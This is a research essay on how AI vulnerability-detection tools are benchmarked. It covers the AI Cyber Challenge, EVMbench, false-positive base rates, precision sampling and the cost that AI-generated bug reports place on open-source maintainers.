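DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws in real software, as NIST had tried with Wireshark. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams ran without human help for about 143 hours on 24 open-source projects. The organisers had written most of the 63 target flaws by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities, so that no language model could have seen them in training.

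*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the contest. An input that triggered a flaw earned one or two points, and a working patch earned three to six. Teams could earn more by judging static-analysis warnings and linking related findings. A low rate of correct submissions reduced a team's total. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7.

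The points were a poor measure of how well each system found flaws. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to system reliability. Wireshark alone needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably caused the second- and third-placed teams' systems to fail.

They also ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the parts of the programs that contained the planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Between them, the seven AI systems found 22 of the 29 that the fuzzer missed. Those 22 are better evidence of what the language models added than the total number the AI systems found, because an older tool could have found many of the others.

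Automatic checks can accept wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents write patches, then had experts review by hand those that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Of 53 such patches from Claude Code, 20 were wrong, as were 26 of 57 from a simpler agent. Some of the wrong patches put a fixed limit on how many times a loop could run but didn't fix the cause of the infinite loop.

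### Real flaws that aren't on the list

According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the contest also gave credit for real flaws that nobody had planted. The seven systems found 25 of them in 10 projects. Most benchmarks can't credit unplanted flaws because they score answers against a fixed list.

EVMbench, for example, tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. In its detection task, the answer key is a list of serious flaws that human auditors reported. If the list for one contract has four flaws and an agent reports two of them plus three others, its recall is 50%. The other three may be false alarms or real flaws that the auditors missed, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) that it has no reliable way to tell. The score therefore ignores them, so it doesn't reward an agent for finding new vulnerabilities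 or penalize it for false alarms, however many it reports.

The list can also contain flaws that don't exist. OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells smart-contract audits, reviewed only the newest part of EVMbench and judged four of the high-severity flaws listed there invalid. One supposedly let an attacker cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. The second cancellation would fail because the first erases the order's owner, and the program doesn't cancel orders without an owner. An agent that correctly left this flaw out of its report would get a lower recall score.

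CyberGym can miss real vulnerabilities in a similar way. It counts an input that crashes both versions of a program as a failure, but that input may have triggered a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Wang and colleagues examined such inputs from the agents and discovered 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### Flaws in the training data

A published flaw can easily end up in both a model's training data and its test. For example, a maintainer publishes a fix and a CVE record in 2023, a developer trains a model on code and web pages collected in 2025, and an evaluator tests that model on the unfixed code in 2026. The model gets the same score whether it found the flaw by analysing the code or had memorised the CVE record.

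In 2022, Kang and colleagues re-examined a model for sorting static-analysis warnings and found that the correct answers had leaked into the data it used for its predictions, which made it look much more accurate than it was. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of leakage by adding 20% of the test data to a model's training data, which raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11. The paper also reviewed 72 security papers that used language models and found definite or likely data leakage in more than a fifth of them.

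Most public test sets are exposed to this problem. *OpenAnt* (2026) argues that Juliet is probably in the training data of modern models, and all of CyberGym's flaws were public by April 2025. But direct tests have mostly found little effect:

- Wang and colleagues found no strong sign of it in CyberGym.
- Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, found no measurable advantage on 834 samples from the Linux kernel.
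- In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), models made reasoning errors about as often on CVEs from after their training.
- The researchers behind *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gave three models nothing but the case names from a public Java test set. The models guessed the labels with 50% to 52% accuracy, which is chance. A model could still recognise the code, so this rules out only the crudest kind of memorisation.

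These results are only partly reassuring, because the best model that Wang and colleagues tested solved only 22% of the tasks, which left few successes that memory could explain. Someone should repeat the test on models that score above 80%. A practical way to do this is to give each model a separate score on flaws published after its training data ends, as *JavaVulBench* (2026) does.

The cleanest test for memorisation uses flaws that didn't exist when the developers trained the models. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, collected 22 attacks on smart contracts that happened after the release of every model they tested. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, compared with 47.5% for the best agent on EVMbench's older ones, so the agents probably didn't rely on memory to detect flaws. No agent succeeded in any of 110 attempts to exploit the newer flaws, although the best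 agent on EVMbench had exploited about 72% of the flaws in that benchmark's exploitation task. We can't tell whether the agents failed because they could no longer rely on memory or because Peng and colleagues had made the task harder, by requiring agents to prepare a profitable attack on a copy of the live blockchain without hints.

### Balanced sets and disputed samples

Writing new code for the test avoids most of the memorisation problem. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, did this for its Deception Benchmark, published in 2026. According to AWS's *The state of AI for security*, the benchmark has 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, and 9,695 of those samples count towards the score. About half are vulnerable. The rest look dangerous but contain something that blocks the attack. AWS keeps the labels secret.

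In 2,707 of the scored samples, the code stays the same but its surroundings change. For example, a network rule may block an attack that would otherwise work. The model therefore receives the context it needs, which Risse and colleagues complained was missing. Models did even worse on these samples than on the others.

AWS tested 12 models, giving each one attempt per sample and no tools. It used a plain prompt and one that asked for proof that an exploit would work:

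| Model | Prompt | Safe code flagged | Vulnerable code missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Plain | 41.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof of exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 81.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proof of exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Mistral Large | Plain | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large | Proof of exploit | 49.3% | 20.6% |

No model got both error rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for production use. AWS removed samples that leading models found easy, so the error rates don't estimate how often the models would be wrong on ordinary code. The rates also don't apply to agents that can run the program.

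Throwing out the easy samples can raise the share of wrong labels, because a good model will appear to fail on a mislabeled sample, making that sample more likely to be kept. AWS therefore had several reviewers check each label without seeing each other's verdicts, and humans decided the cases that remained unresolved. AWS moved samples with disputed labels to the unscored pool rather than changing the labels. A human review of 100 random scored samples then found no errors, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

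Dropping samples that reviewers disagree about almost certainly removes some of the hard cases. It makes sense to drop a sample if the label is wrong or the code doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. But reviewers will also disagree when a sample has a definite answer that some of them missed, and those samples best separate an excellent model from a decent one. The loss is probably greater where the reviewers are language models, as some of AWS's were, because they are likely to disagree about the same code that the models under test find difficult.

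AWS did not break down the 5,127 unscored samples in its announcement, so the size of the effect is unclear. Suppose reviewers dispute 10% of a test, and a model gets 80% of the remainder right. Its accuracy on the whole test could be anywhere from 72% to 82%. Removing disputed samples is still reasonable, and better than guessing at their labels, but AWS should report how many it removed and how often each model agreed with their original labels.

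### Which lessons from SATE survived?

| | Function pairs | CyberGym | AI Cyber Challenge | Deception Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, real programs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flaws not public before the test | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate score on safe code | Yes | No | In part | Yes |
| Credit for real flaws not on the list | No | No | Yes | No |

AI benchmarks now commonly follow NIST's practice of pairing each flaw with its fix and requiring an input that proves the flaw is real. They are also much larger than the 75-bug Wireshark test. But they still face a trade-off between realistic code and complete labels, and they repeat some of the old mistakes.

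The loose matching rule matters most. NIST's analysts compared each warning with the recorded path to the bug, whereas CyberGym accepts any crash that disappears in the newer version. CyberGym's rule saves a lot of labour, but it accepted the 89 inputs that triggered the wrong flaw.

The AI Cyber Challenge repeated two problems from SATE. NIST had warned against planting bugs that hide one another, but in the PDF library pdfbox, one flaw that made the program hang kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach two others. In the network tool shadowsocks, the organisers counted five memory errors in the same function as five flaws, though they differed only by line number. Several systems merged them and lost credit. NIST's analysts had also struggled to decide what counts as a separate flaw in Nagios, and there still isn't an agreed answer.

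A benchmark with correct labels can still produce wrong scores if its scoring script misreads the model's output. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test knowledge rather than the ability to find flaws. One benchmark's script cut off each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts with its reasoning, so the script recorded empty answers, and fixing this raised the model's score by 86 percentage points.

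## How many false positives are too many, and how should they be measured?

Suppose a tool reports 80% of the vulnerable places in the code it searches and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. On a test set that is half vulnerable, its precision is 94%. On a program with 100,000 places, of which 100 are vulnerable, it makes 80 correct reports and 4,995 wrong ones, and its precision is 1.6%.

This is the base-rate problem. The program has 999 safe places for every vulnerable one, so even a small error rate on safe code produces far more false reports than true ones. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *v* the share of places that are vulnerable, then:

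precision = *rv* / (*rv* + *f*(1 − *v*))

Better recall would barely improve precision, which would still be only 2% if the tool found all 100 vulnerabilities. For half of its reports to be right at 80% recall, the tool could wrongly flag no more than 80 of the 99,900 safe places, a false-positive rate of 0.08%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson similarly concluded that the false alarm rate limits how well systems that watch computers for break-ins can perform, and that the rate they need may be unattainably low.

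Published AI results have the same problem. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), the best performer on a test of single functions was the researchers' own security model, with a precision of 90%, a false-positive rate of 9.7% and an F1 of 0.873. These figures imply a recall of about 84% and a test set in which roughly half the functions were vulnerable. With the same recall and false-positive rate in a program where one function in a thousand was vulnerable, the model's precision would be about 0.9%. A tool that only just met AWS's minimum standard of 10% for each kind of error would also have a precision of about 0.9% in that program.

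These projections are probably too pessimistic. AWS designed its safe samples to look dangerous, whereas much ordinary code does not, so the false-positive rate should be lower in real programs than on the benchmark. How much lower can only be found by testing. The rate also depends on what the tester counts as a place. If the 100,000 places are functions of 20 lines each, the same 4,995 false reports are 5% of the safe functions but about 0.25% of the lines.

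A buyer can't tell from a false-positive rate on a balanced benchmark how many of a tool's reports will be wrong in use. To find out, someone has to run the tool on real code and check its reports.

### What users put up with

Coverity began selling a static analysis tool in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. According to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010), users tended to ignore the tool once more than 30% of its reports were false. The company aimed to keep false positives below 20% in its established checks, and it usually chose raising fewer false alarms over finding more bugs.

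These percentages are shares of the reports, so they correspond to precisions of 70% and 80%. They are one company's rule of thumb, and the article gives no data for the 30% figure. It does describe how users who have seen many false alarms start to dismiss complicated reports as false, including correct ones, which lowers their trust further. One customer's program used a block of memory after freeing it, and the programmer insisted this was fine because nothing had allocated memory in between. An evaluator who relies on users' labels will therefore count real bugs like this one as false positives.

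The order of the reports also matters. Bessey and colleagues found that people tended to dismiss the tool if roughly the first three reports were false. And for many years, Coverity didn't offer checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. The tool could find these errors fairly easily, but many users couldn't follow the explanations, so Coverity gave up some recall to keep their trust.

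Coverity's customers needed to label each report only once, because the tool reapplied the label whenever the same report came up again. Reapplying labels may be harder with a language model, which can describe the same false alarm differently on each run or raise it only on some runs. Coverity banned randomness from its analysis because users wanted the same results every time.

Google's engineers measure false alarms by what developers do about them. The 2018 article *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* defines an "effective false positive" as a warning on which the developer takes no positive action. This includes a correct warning if the developer doesn't understand it and takes no action, but excludes an incorrect one if the developer changes the code anyway to make it more readable.

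Google's limit on effective false positives depends on how much a warning interrupts people. Google allows none from checks that stop a program from compiling, and up to 10% from warnings shown during code review. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on a warning, and if the ratio of "Not useful" clicks goes above 10%, Google turns the analyser off until its author improves it. In early 2018, developers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. The clicks only roughly measure effective false positives, since a warning that everyone ignores gets neither click.

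This measure is useful for improving a tool. One Google check warned programmers who passed too many values to a text-formatting function, and about once a week somebody complained that the warning was wrong. The warning was right every time, and the complaints stopped after the team reworded it. But the measure is poor evidence of whether a model finds real vulnerabilities, because a developer can ignore a serious flaw for lack of time or understanding.

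A tool's measured precision can depend heavily on what counts as confirming a warning. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a static analysis tool for Java. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings, but developers fixed only 16% of the warnings. The tool's precision was therefore 44% if filing a report counts as confirmation, and 16% if only a fix does.

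Sonar, which sells the static analysis tool SonarQube, advertises a false-positive rate of 3.2%, based on more than 137 million issues that users gave feedback on in 2025. That rate excludes issues that drew no feedback, many of which would be effective false positives by Google's definition, so it can't be compared with Google's 10% or Coverity's 30%.

### Eleven detectors on whole projects

A 2026 study tested five specialised language-model methods, two general coding agents (Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) and four static analysis tools on whole projects in C, C++ and Java. The researchers first tested the detectors on 265 known vulnerabilities of eight CWE types. They then ran them on 24 current projects or parts of projects that had no list of known vulnerabilities, and judged up to 300 warnings from each tool on each one.

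The table gives results for six of the detectors, calculated from the study's counts for only the types of flaw each tool supports.

| Detector | Recall, known flaws | Precision, known flaws | Warnings judged, current code | Precision, current code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 62% | 46% | 44 | 80% |
| Claude Code | 72% | 31% | 131 | 21% |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | 31% | 7% | 268 | 21% |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 2% | 3% | 414 | 5% |
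| CodeQL | 14% | 3% | 829 | 15% |
| Semgrep | 3% | 0.3% | 369 | 7% |

(IRIS and RepoAudit are specialised language-model methods; CodeQL and Semgrep are traditional tools.)

Only Codex on current code came within Coverity's 30% limit. Across all the detectors, 5,896 of the 6,442 judged warnings (92%) were false. The precision figures for known flaws are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers counted a warning about a vulnerable file as false if it didn't match the known flaw. Some of those warnings may have been about real but unlisted flaws.

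Codex also labelled the warnings on the current code as true or false, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of these labels by hand and found 94% correct. For each tool on each project, they checked up to five warnings labelled true and up to five labelled false. That should have covered most of Codex's 44 warnings, so self-grading probably doesn't explain much of its lead.

Codex made fewer reports than Claude Code, but more of them were correct, 35 against 28. It also used its tools more before reporting, taking about 32 actions per warning to Claude Code's 21. The researchers think this extra checking helps explain its better precision, but it's hard to be sure because the agents differ in both model and harness.

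A newer model didn't always improve precision. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5.4 raised IRIS's precision on current code from 2% to 21%, but replacing Sonnet 3.5 with GPT-5.4 lowered RepoAudit's precision from 7% to 5%. RepoAudit uses the model mainly to describe paths through the code and then applies fixed rules, so a better model can't correct a mistake in the rules.

The study assigned one main cause to each of the 5,896 false positives:

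- **Harmless code mistaken for dangerous code (3,734, or 63%).** IRIS, for example, treated a routine Java operation that stores a value in a table as a point where an attacker's input could do damage.
- **Missing context from other functions or files (861, or 15%).** Claude Code reported that a function in the Linux kernel returned early without releasing some memory, but the function that called it did the cleaning up. This is the `save_name` problem again, with the safeguard in the caller.
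- **An overlooked safeguard (543, or 9%).** The code had a check or a clean-up step on the path that the tool examined, and the tool missed it.
- **An impossible path (401, or 7%).** In the text editor Vim, a model assumed that two versions of a function, written for different operating systems, would run in the same program.

The other 357 had various causes, such as misread data types.

These shares mostly describe the noisiest detectors. IRIS with GPT-4 produced 1,870 of the false positives, including 44% of those in the largest category. For CodeQL, missing context was the most common cause, at 36%. The researchers assigned each warning the first cause that applied from a fixed list starting with mistaken code, so a warning with several faults would usually be counted as mistaken code. Codex did most of this labelling too, and it agreed with the human reviewers on 88% of the 425 cases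 they checked.

False positives often come in groups. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings about the multimedia program GPAC, nearly all the C and C++ warnings it produced in this part of the study. Of these, 4,827 were false positives with the same cause. Certain functions in GPAC always return a valid result by convention, so the programmers don't check for a missing one. A reviewer who knew this could dismiss all 4,827 together, while one who didn't might investigate dozens before noticing the pattern. The number of separate causes behind the false positives is therefore worth reporting alongside the total.

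### Should a tool aim for zero?

An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's points out that anyone can write a tool with no false positives by having it report no bugs at all. A low false-positive figure therefore means little without some measure of the bugs the tool missed.

Leano (2026) argues in *Xint's False Positive Rate* that a useful tool shouldn't aim for zero false positives. Xint sells an AI vulnerability scanner and advertises a false-positive rate below 25%, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on its figures. A tool that reports only what it can reproduce with a working attack will leave out real flaws for which it failed to build one. It will also leave out code that is safe in one configuration and vulnerable in another. Strict scoring may count such code as a false positive, but a defender would want to know about it.

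This is a good argument against using a working attack as the only filter. It doesn't show that a false-positive rate of 20% is better than one of 5%, since a better tool could reduce both false positives and misses. An alternative is to report the unreproduced findings separately, with their own precision, so readers can decide whether to look at them.

*RealVuln* goes further in favour of recall. It objects to F1 for weighting precision and recall equally, when a missed vulnerability can lead to a breach and a false positive only takes up an analyst's time. If checking a report costs *c* and catching a vulnerability saves *L*, a report is worth checking whenever the tool's precision exceeds *c*/*L*. For example, if catching a vulnerability saves 100 times what a check costs, a precision of just over 1% is enough.

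But that calculation assumes somebody will read all the reports. Coverity's customers stopped reading when precision fell to about 70%, although by this standard the average report was still well worth checking. The acceptable share of false positives therefore depends on who receives the reports. A specialist team looking for one serious flaw in a web browser could reasonably work through a list that is 90% false positives, but a volunteer maintainer who receives the same list without asking for it probably won't.

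### Estimating precision from a random sample

Few people can check thousands of findings, so a developer usually has to estimate precision from a sample. How the sample is chosen matters more than its size. NIST acknowledged that in its 2008 exercise it had analysed a small, non-random subset of the warnings and that the results might not generalise. For the 2009 round, it selected some of the warnings at random.

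In a sound procedure, the developer merges duplicates, finalizes the list of findings, and draws a random sample before anyone has looked at the results. An assessor then judges every finding in the sample. Findings the assessor can't settle stay in the total as a separate category, because dropping them would usually raise the reported precision.

If *k* of *n* sampled findings turn out to be correct, the estimated precision is *k*/*n*. A 95% interval, calculated by Wilson's method, runs between these two values:

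(*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

For an observed precision of 70%, this gives:

| Findings checked | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval requires checking about four times as many findings. The length of the full list hardly matters unless the sample covers a large part of it, so 400 checks are about as informative for 40,000 findings as for 4,000. Even if all 20 findings in a small sample are correct, the true precision could still be as low as 84%.

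The same arithmetic applies to recall. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested models on past vulnerabilities in Airbnb's code. GPT-5.5 caught 57% of 40 flaws when it reviewed the code changes that had introduced them. The interval was 42% to 72%, so another model could score ten points higher by luck alone.

No interval can correct for checking only the most promising findings. Xint's scan of the encryption library OpenSSL flagged 411 possible vulnerabilities and rated 17 of them critical. Its researchers tested those 17 and confirmed 14, and Leano reports a false-positive rate of 18%. Because the 17 were chosen for their critical rating, that rate doesn't cover the other 394 findings. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, the interval for the rate would run from 6% to 41%, well beyond the advertised 25%.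 The precision of the whole list could be anywhere from 3%, if all 394 untested findings are false, to 99%, if all are real.

The share of real flaws in the scanner's full output is probably well below the 82% that Xint found among the critical findings. A scanner is likely to give its highest ratings to the flaws for which it has the clearest evidence, and those are also the most likely to be real. Leano acknowledges that false positives may not be evenly spread across severity levels, but defends the method by arguing that security teams look at the most severe findings first. That's a fair defence if Xint presents 18% as the error rate among critical findings rather than across the scanner's full output.

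Xint could measure both without checking every finding. Suppose its researchers also drew 60 of the other 394 findings at random and confirmed 12, or 20%. The estimate for the full list would be the 14 confirmed critical findings plus 20% of 394, which is about 93 real flaws out of 411, or 23%. This is a stratified sample, in which the assessor samples each severity level separately and weights each result by the number of findings at that level.

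Leaving out the weights can also make a tool look worse than it is. In the project-scale study, 86% of the CodeQL warnings judged in C and C++ code were false. But the researchers judged 300 of the 6,345 warnings on GPAC and all 284 on the chat program BitlBee, so the two programs had almost equal influence on that figure. Weighting each program by its full number of warnings lowers the false share to 77%. The weighted figure better describes the full list, but most of that list comes from GPAC, so the figure is weak evidence of how CodeQL would do on another program.

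## What does it cost to check a finding, and who pays?

Low precision is expensive because someone has to check the wrong reports to find the right ones. Suppose a scan costs *S* and returns *N* findings, a share *p* of which are real, and each finding takes *h* hours to check at an hourly wage of *w*. Then:

cost per confirmed vulnerability = (*S* + *N* × *h* × *w*) / (*N* × *p*)

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* gives figures for most of these quantities. The company had Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan a business application of 1.8 million lines. The scan cost $315 in model time and returned 3,560 findings. Contrast assumed that a security engineer costs $72 an hour and needs 30 minutes to check each finding, so checking them all would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000.

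Contrast didn't publish a precision figure for this scan, though it called the vast majority of the findings noise. If 10% were real, each confirmed vulnerability would cost about $360. If 50% were real, it would cost about $72. The table adds other checking times and a precision of 1%:

| Time per finding | 1% real | 10% real | 50% real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $1,209 | $121 | $24 |
| 30 minutes | $3,609 | $361 | $72 |
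| 4 hours | $28,809 | $2,881 | $576 |

The model costs nine cents per finding, so a cheaper one would save almost nothing. Either doubling the precision or halving the checking time would cut the total cost roughly in half.

The 30 minutes is an assumption, which Contrast calls conservative. It may be too long if many findings are repeats that an engineer can dismiss together. When Contrast ran the same kind of scan three times on a smaller application, it got 45, 47 and 47 findings, but counted only about 35 different ones across all three runs. Unless that comparison left some findings out, each run contained at least ten repeats.

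The formula also leaves out repairs. According to Contrast Security's *AppSec Overflow 2026* (2026), development teams fix an average of 3.4 vulnerabilities per application per month. If 10% of the 3,560 findings were real, fixing them at that rate would take almost nine years.

Contrast has a commercial interest in these results. It sells runtime security, which monitors programs while they run, and its post recommends it as the remedy for the noise from AI scanners. The arithmetic is still correct, and readers can put in their own numbers.

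### Do better scans pay for themselves?

Contrast argues that spending more on a scan only moves the cost around. Its figures for the smaller application, which has 50,000 lines, suggest otherwise. It compared a simple prompt, a multi-agent system with a separate agent for each type of vulnerability, and Anthropic's commercial scanner, Claude Security. The last column adds a 30-minute check to the scan cost:

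| Scanner | Findings | Scan cost | Scan and check, per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 36 | $3 | $36.08 |
| Multi-agent | 8 | $50 | $42.25 |
| Claude Security | 19 | $236 | $48.42 |

The multi-agent scan cost 75 times as much per finding as the simple one, but only 17% more once the engineer's time is included. It would cost less per confirmed vulnerability if, for example, 36% of its findings were real and 30% of the simple scan's were. Contrast checked every serious finding from this experiment but didn't publish the share that were real for each scanner, so readers can't tell which scan cost less per confirmed vulnerability.

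Contrast does estimate that a multi-agent scan of the large application would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model use, which would eliminate this advantage. It based the estimate on a partial scan. Scaling up the $50 scan in proportion to code size gives only $1,800. Costs can grow faster than code size, but the simple scan, which Contrast ran in full on both applications, cost only about three times what proportional scaling predicts. The multi-agent estimate is 24 to 59 times the proportional figure, so it needs better evidence than a partial scan.

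The three scanners agreed on three of 59 findings, or 5%. Press coverage often quotes this figure alongside the $315 scan, but it comes from the smaller application. The published counts appear inconsistent. Contrast says 42 of the findings came from only one scanner each, which leaves 14 that came from two. The 59 findings would then account for 79 reports, but the scanners returned 63. Perhaps some reports covered more than one flaw.

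Agreement between the scans didn't pick out the real findings here, so a team couldn't have used it to save work. The multi-agent scan and Claude Security both found the two clearest real flaws, which let users get around access controls, but the simple scan found neither. A team that read only the unanimous findings would have missed both flaws.

Repeating a scan also creates new work. Only six of the roughly 35 different findings from the simple scan appeared in all three runs, and about half appeared in just one. A company that scans its code every week would keep getting new findings even if the code hadn't changed.

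### How long does a check take?

Early research mostly explained why developers avoided checking warnings, not how long the checks took. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). All thought the tools were beneficial, but false positives and the way warnings were presented discouraged their use.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, estimate how long it takes to review warnings at the Chinese technology company Tencent. A developer reviews every warning from the company's own static analysis tool, and a second person reviews those the developer considers false. Each review takes about ten minutes, an estimate based on interviews with five employees rather than timed reviews.

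Under this system, a false alarm takes twice as long to review as a real bug. The study's dataset had 328 false alarms and 105 real bugs, so reviewers would spend about 72 minutes for each real bug they found, including the time spent on false alarms. The researchers had excluded many false alarms because the surrounding code was missing, and they put the true share of false alarms above 90%. At 90%, reviewers would spend just over three hours for each real bug. The real bugs were ordinary ones, such as division by zero, and most of them probably weren't vulnerabilities.

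At Tencent's pace, the 879 warnings that NIST's analysts judged in SATE V would take 147 hours to review once and 293 hours to review twice. The analysts probably needed longer, since they hadn't written the code. NIST wasn't trying to measure the cost of review in the early rounds. In 2010, someone on the SATE side acknowledged on the Secure Coding mailing list that the exercise hadn't considered cost, in reply to a claim that manual code review was more cost-effective than the tools.

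One review may not be enough to check a finding. In *The Static Analysis Market and You*, Christey (2008), who helped evaluate the results of the first SATE exercise, described its human analysis as "neither reliable nor repeatable". A cost figure based on a single quick look therefore covers a less trustworthy verdict than a figure based on two independent reviews.

Reports to open-source projects can take much longer to assess. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives a figure of hours to days per report for curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. Stenberg leads the project. At four hours and $72 an hour, a report would cost $288 to assess, eight times Contrast's figure. The two cost estimates don't really conflict, because an engineer with 3,560 findings would never spend four hours on each, which would take almost seven years, whereas a maintainer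 has to reach a verdict that users can rely on.

Stenberg adds that better reports take more time to check. A maintainer can quickly reject a report about a function that doesn't exist. If the report correctly describes a missing length check in `save_name`, the maintainer has to trace every caller to find out whether an attacker can control `len`. A contributor to a security mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) likewise says that invented bugs are becoming rarer, but that most of the real ones aren't vulnerabilities an attacker would exploit in practice.

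Precision can improve while the checking time per confirmed vulnerability goes up. Suppose 10% of a project's reports used to be real, and each report took 15 minutes to check. Now 30% are real, but each report takes two hours. The checking time per confirmed vulnerability has risen from two and a half hours to almost seven.

### Who pays for reports that nobody requested?

A company that scans its own code pays for both the scan and the checking, so it has a reason to keep the number of findings manageable. An outsider who scans an open-source project pays only for the scan and leaves the checking to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) attributes the growing load to this imbalance: generative AI has made reports easier to write but not to review.

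Cash bounties for reporting vulnerabilities make this worse. If a finding costs nine cents, a report with a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $500 would be worth submitting, because the expected reward is 50 cents. The maintainer might spend $36 or $288 of time on the same report.

Curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026 after receiving many worthless AI reports, and also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a platform that handles them. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), the project returned to HackerOne about a month later. By October, the problem Stenberg described had changed to a large volume of high-quality reports. Ending the bounty may have driven away some of the worst submitters, but AI tools were also improving, so it's hard to know how much the policy change contributed to the better reports.

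Other projects have also lost bounties. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in March 2026 HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a long-running programme for open-source software. Node.js then paused its own bounty because it had depended on the programme's money.

A small team can receive far more reports than it can handle. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). Many submitters can't answer follow-up questions, so the maintainers have to work out the missing details themselves.

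Duplicate reports add to the work. As more people run similar tools on the same code, several of them will report the same flaw, and a maintainer has to understand each report well enough to tell whether it is a duplicate. If four people report one vulnerability, the maintainer may have to assess up to four reports to make one fix. The formula above should therefore count distinct vulnerabilities, not correct reports.

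Anthropic's own programme also produces duplicates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 duplicates, or 4.4% of Anthropic's candidates, and another 419 that Anthropic withdrew. The true share could be higher, because nobody can mark a duplicate before comparing it with the other findings. But maintainers don't have to deal with duplicates that Anthropic catches before reporting them.

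Open-source organisations have little money to pay for this work. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that the Apache Software Foundation's income is about $2.4 million. Contrast's figure of $128,000 for checking a single scan would be more than 5% of that, and Apache has hundreds of repositories (separate collections of source code). Some larger companies do contribute. GitHub announced in *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* another $5.5 million in funding and cloud-computing credits for its open-source security fund, and work on its reporting system to reduce low-quality reports.

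### Checking findings before maintainers see them

A pilot by GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, moved most of the checking to the people who ran the scan. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how the companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft model did the initial scan and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then verified the remaining findings by hand and worked out fixes, averaging about two days per project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes were in released versions.

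The manual checking took about an hour per report if the two days were one person's work, or almost seven hours if all seven researchers spent two days on each project. At Contrast's wage, checking each report cost Microsoft about $70 to $490.

The maintainers probably saved a lot of time. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick said it used to take 30 to 60 minutes to read and understand a security report. At that pace, even 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, while 99 reports would take 50 to 99 hours. But Microsoft might not have sent all the raw findings without the pilot, and the filtering may have discarded some real flaws. The 55 fixes don't establish the reports' precision, because maintainers may not have got to the other 44 reports yet.

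The Apache Software Foundation tried to prevent unhelpful findings by preparing threat models before scanning its code. A threat model sets out what the software must protect, whom it trusts and which problems are out of scope. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, 75 of its project committees each wrote one, and Apache's security team reviewed each one before using it. Staff then scanned 230 repositories with Claude Mythos 5 over three days in August 2026.

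If the threat model for a program containing `save_name` stated that only trusted code could call the function, the scanner could leave the missing length check out of its report. The maintainers would then not have to explain the same design decision to everyone who reports it. But if the statement was wrong, the scanner would be leaving out a real vulnerability, which is a good reason for the security team's review.

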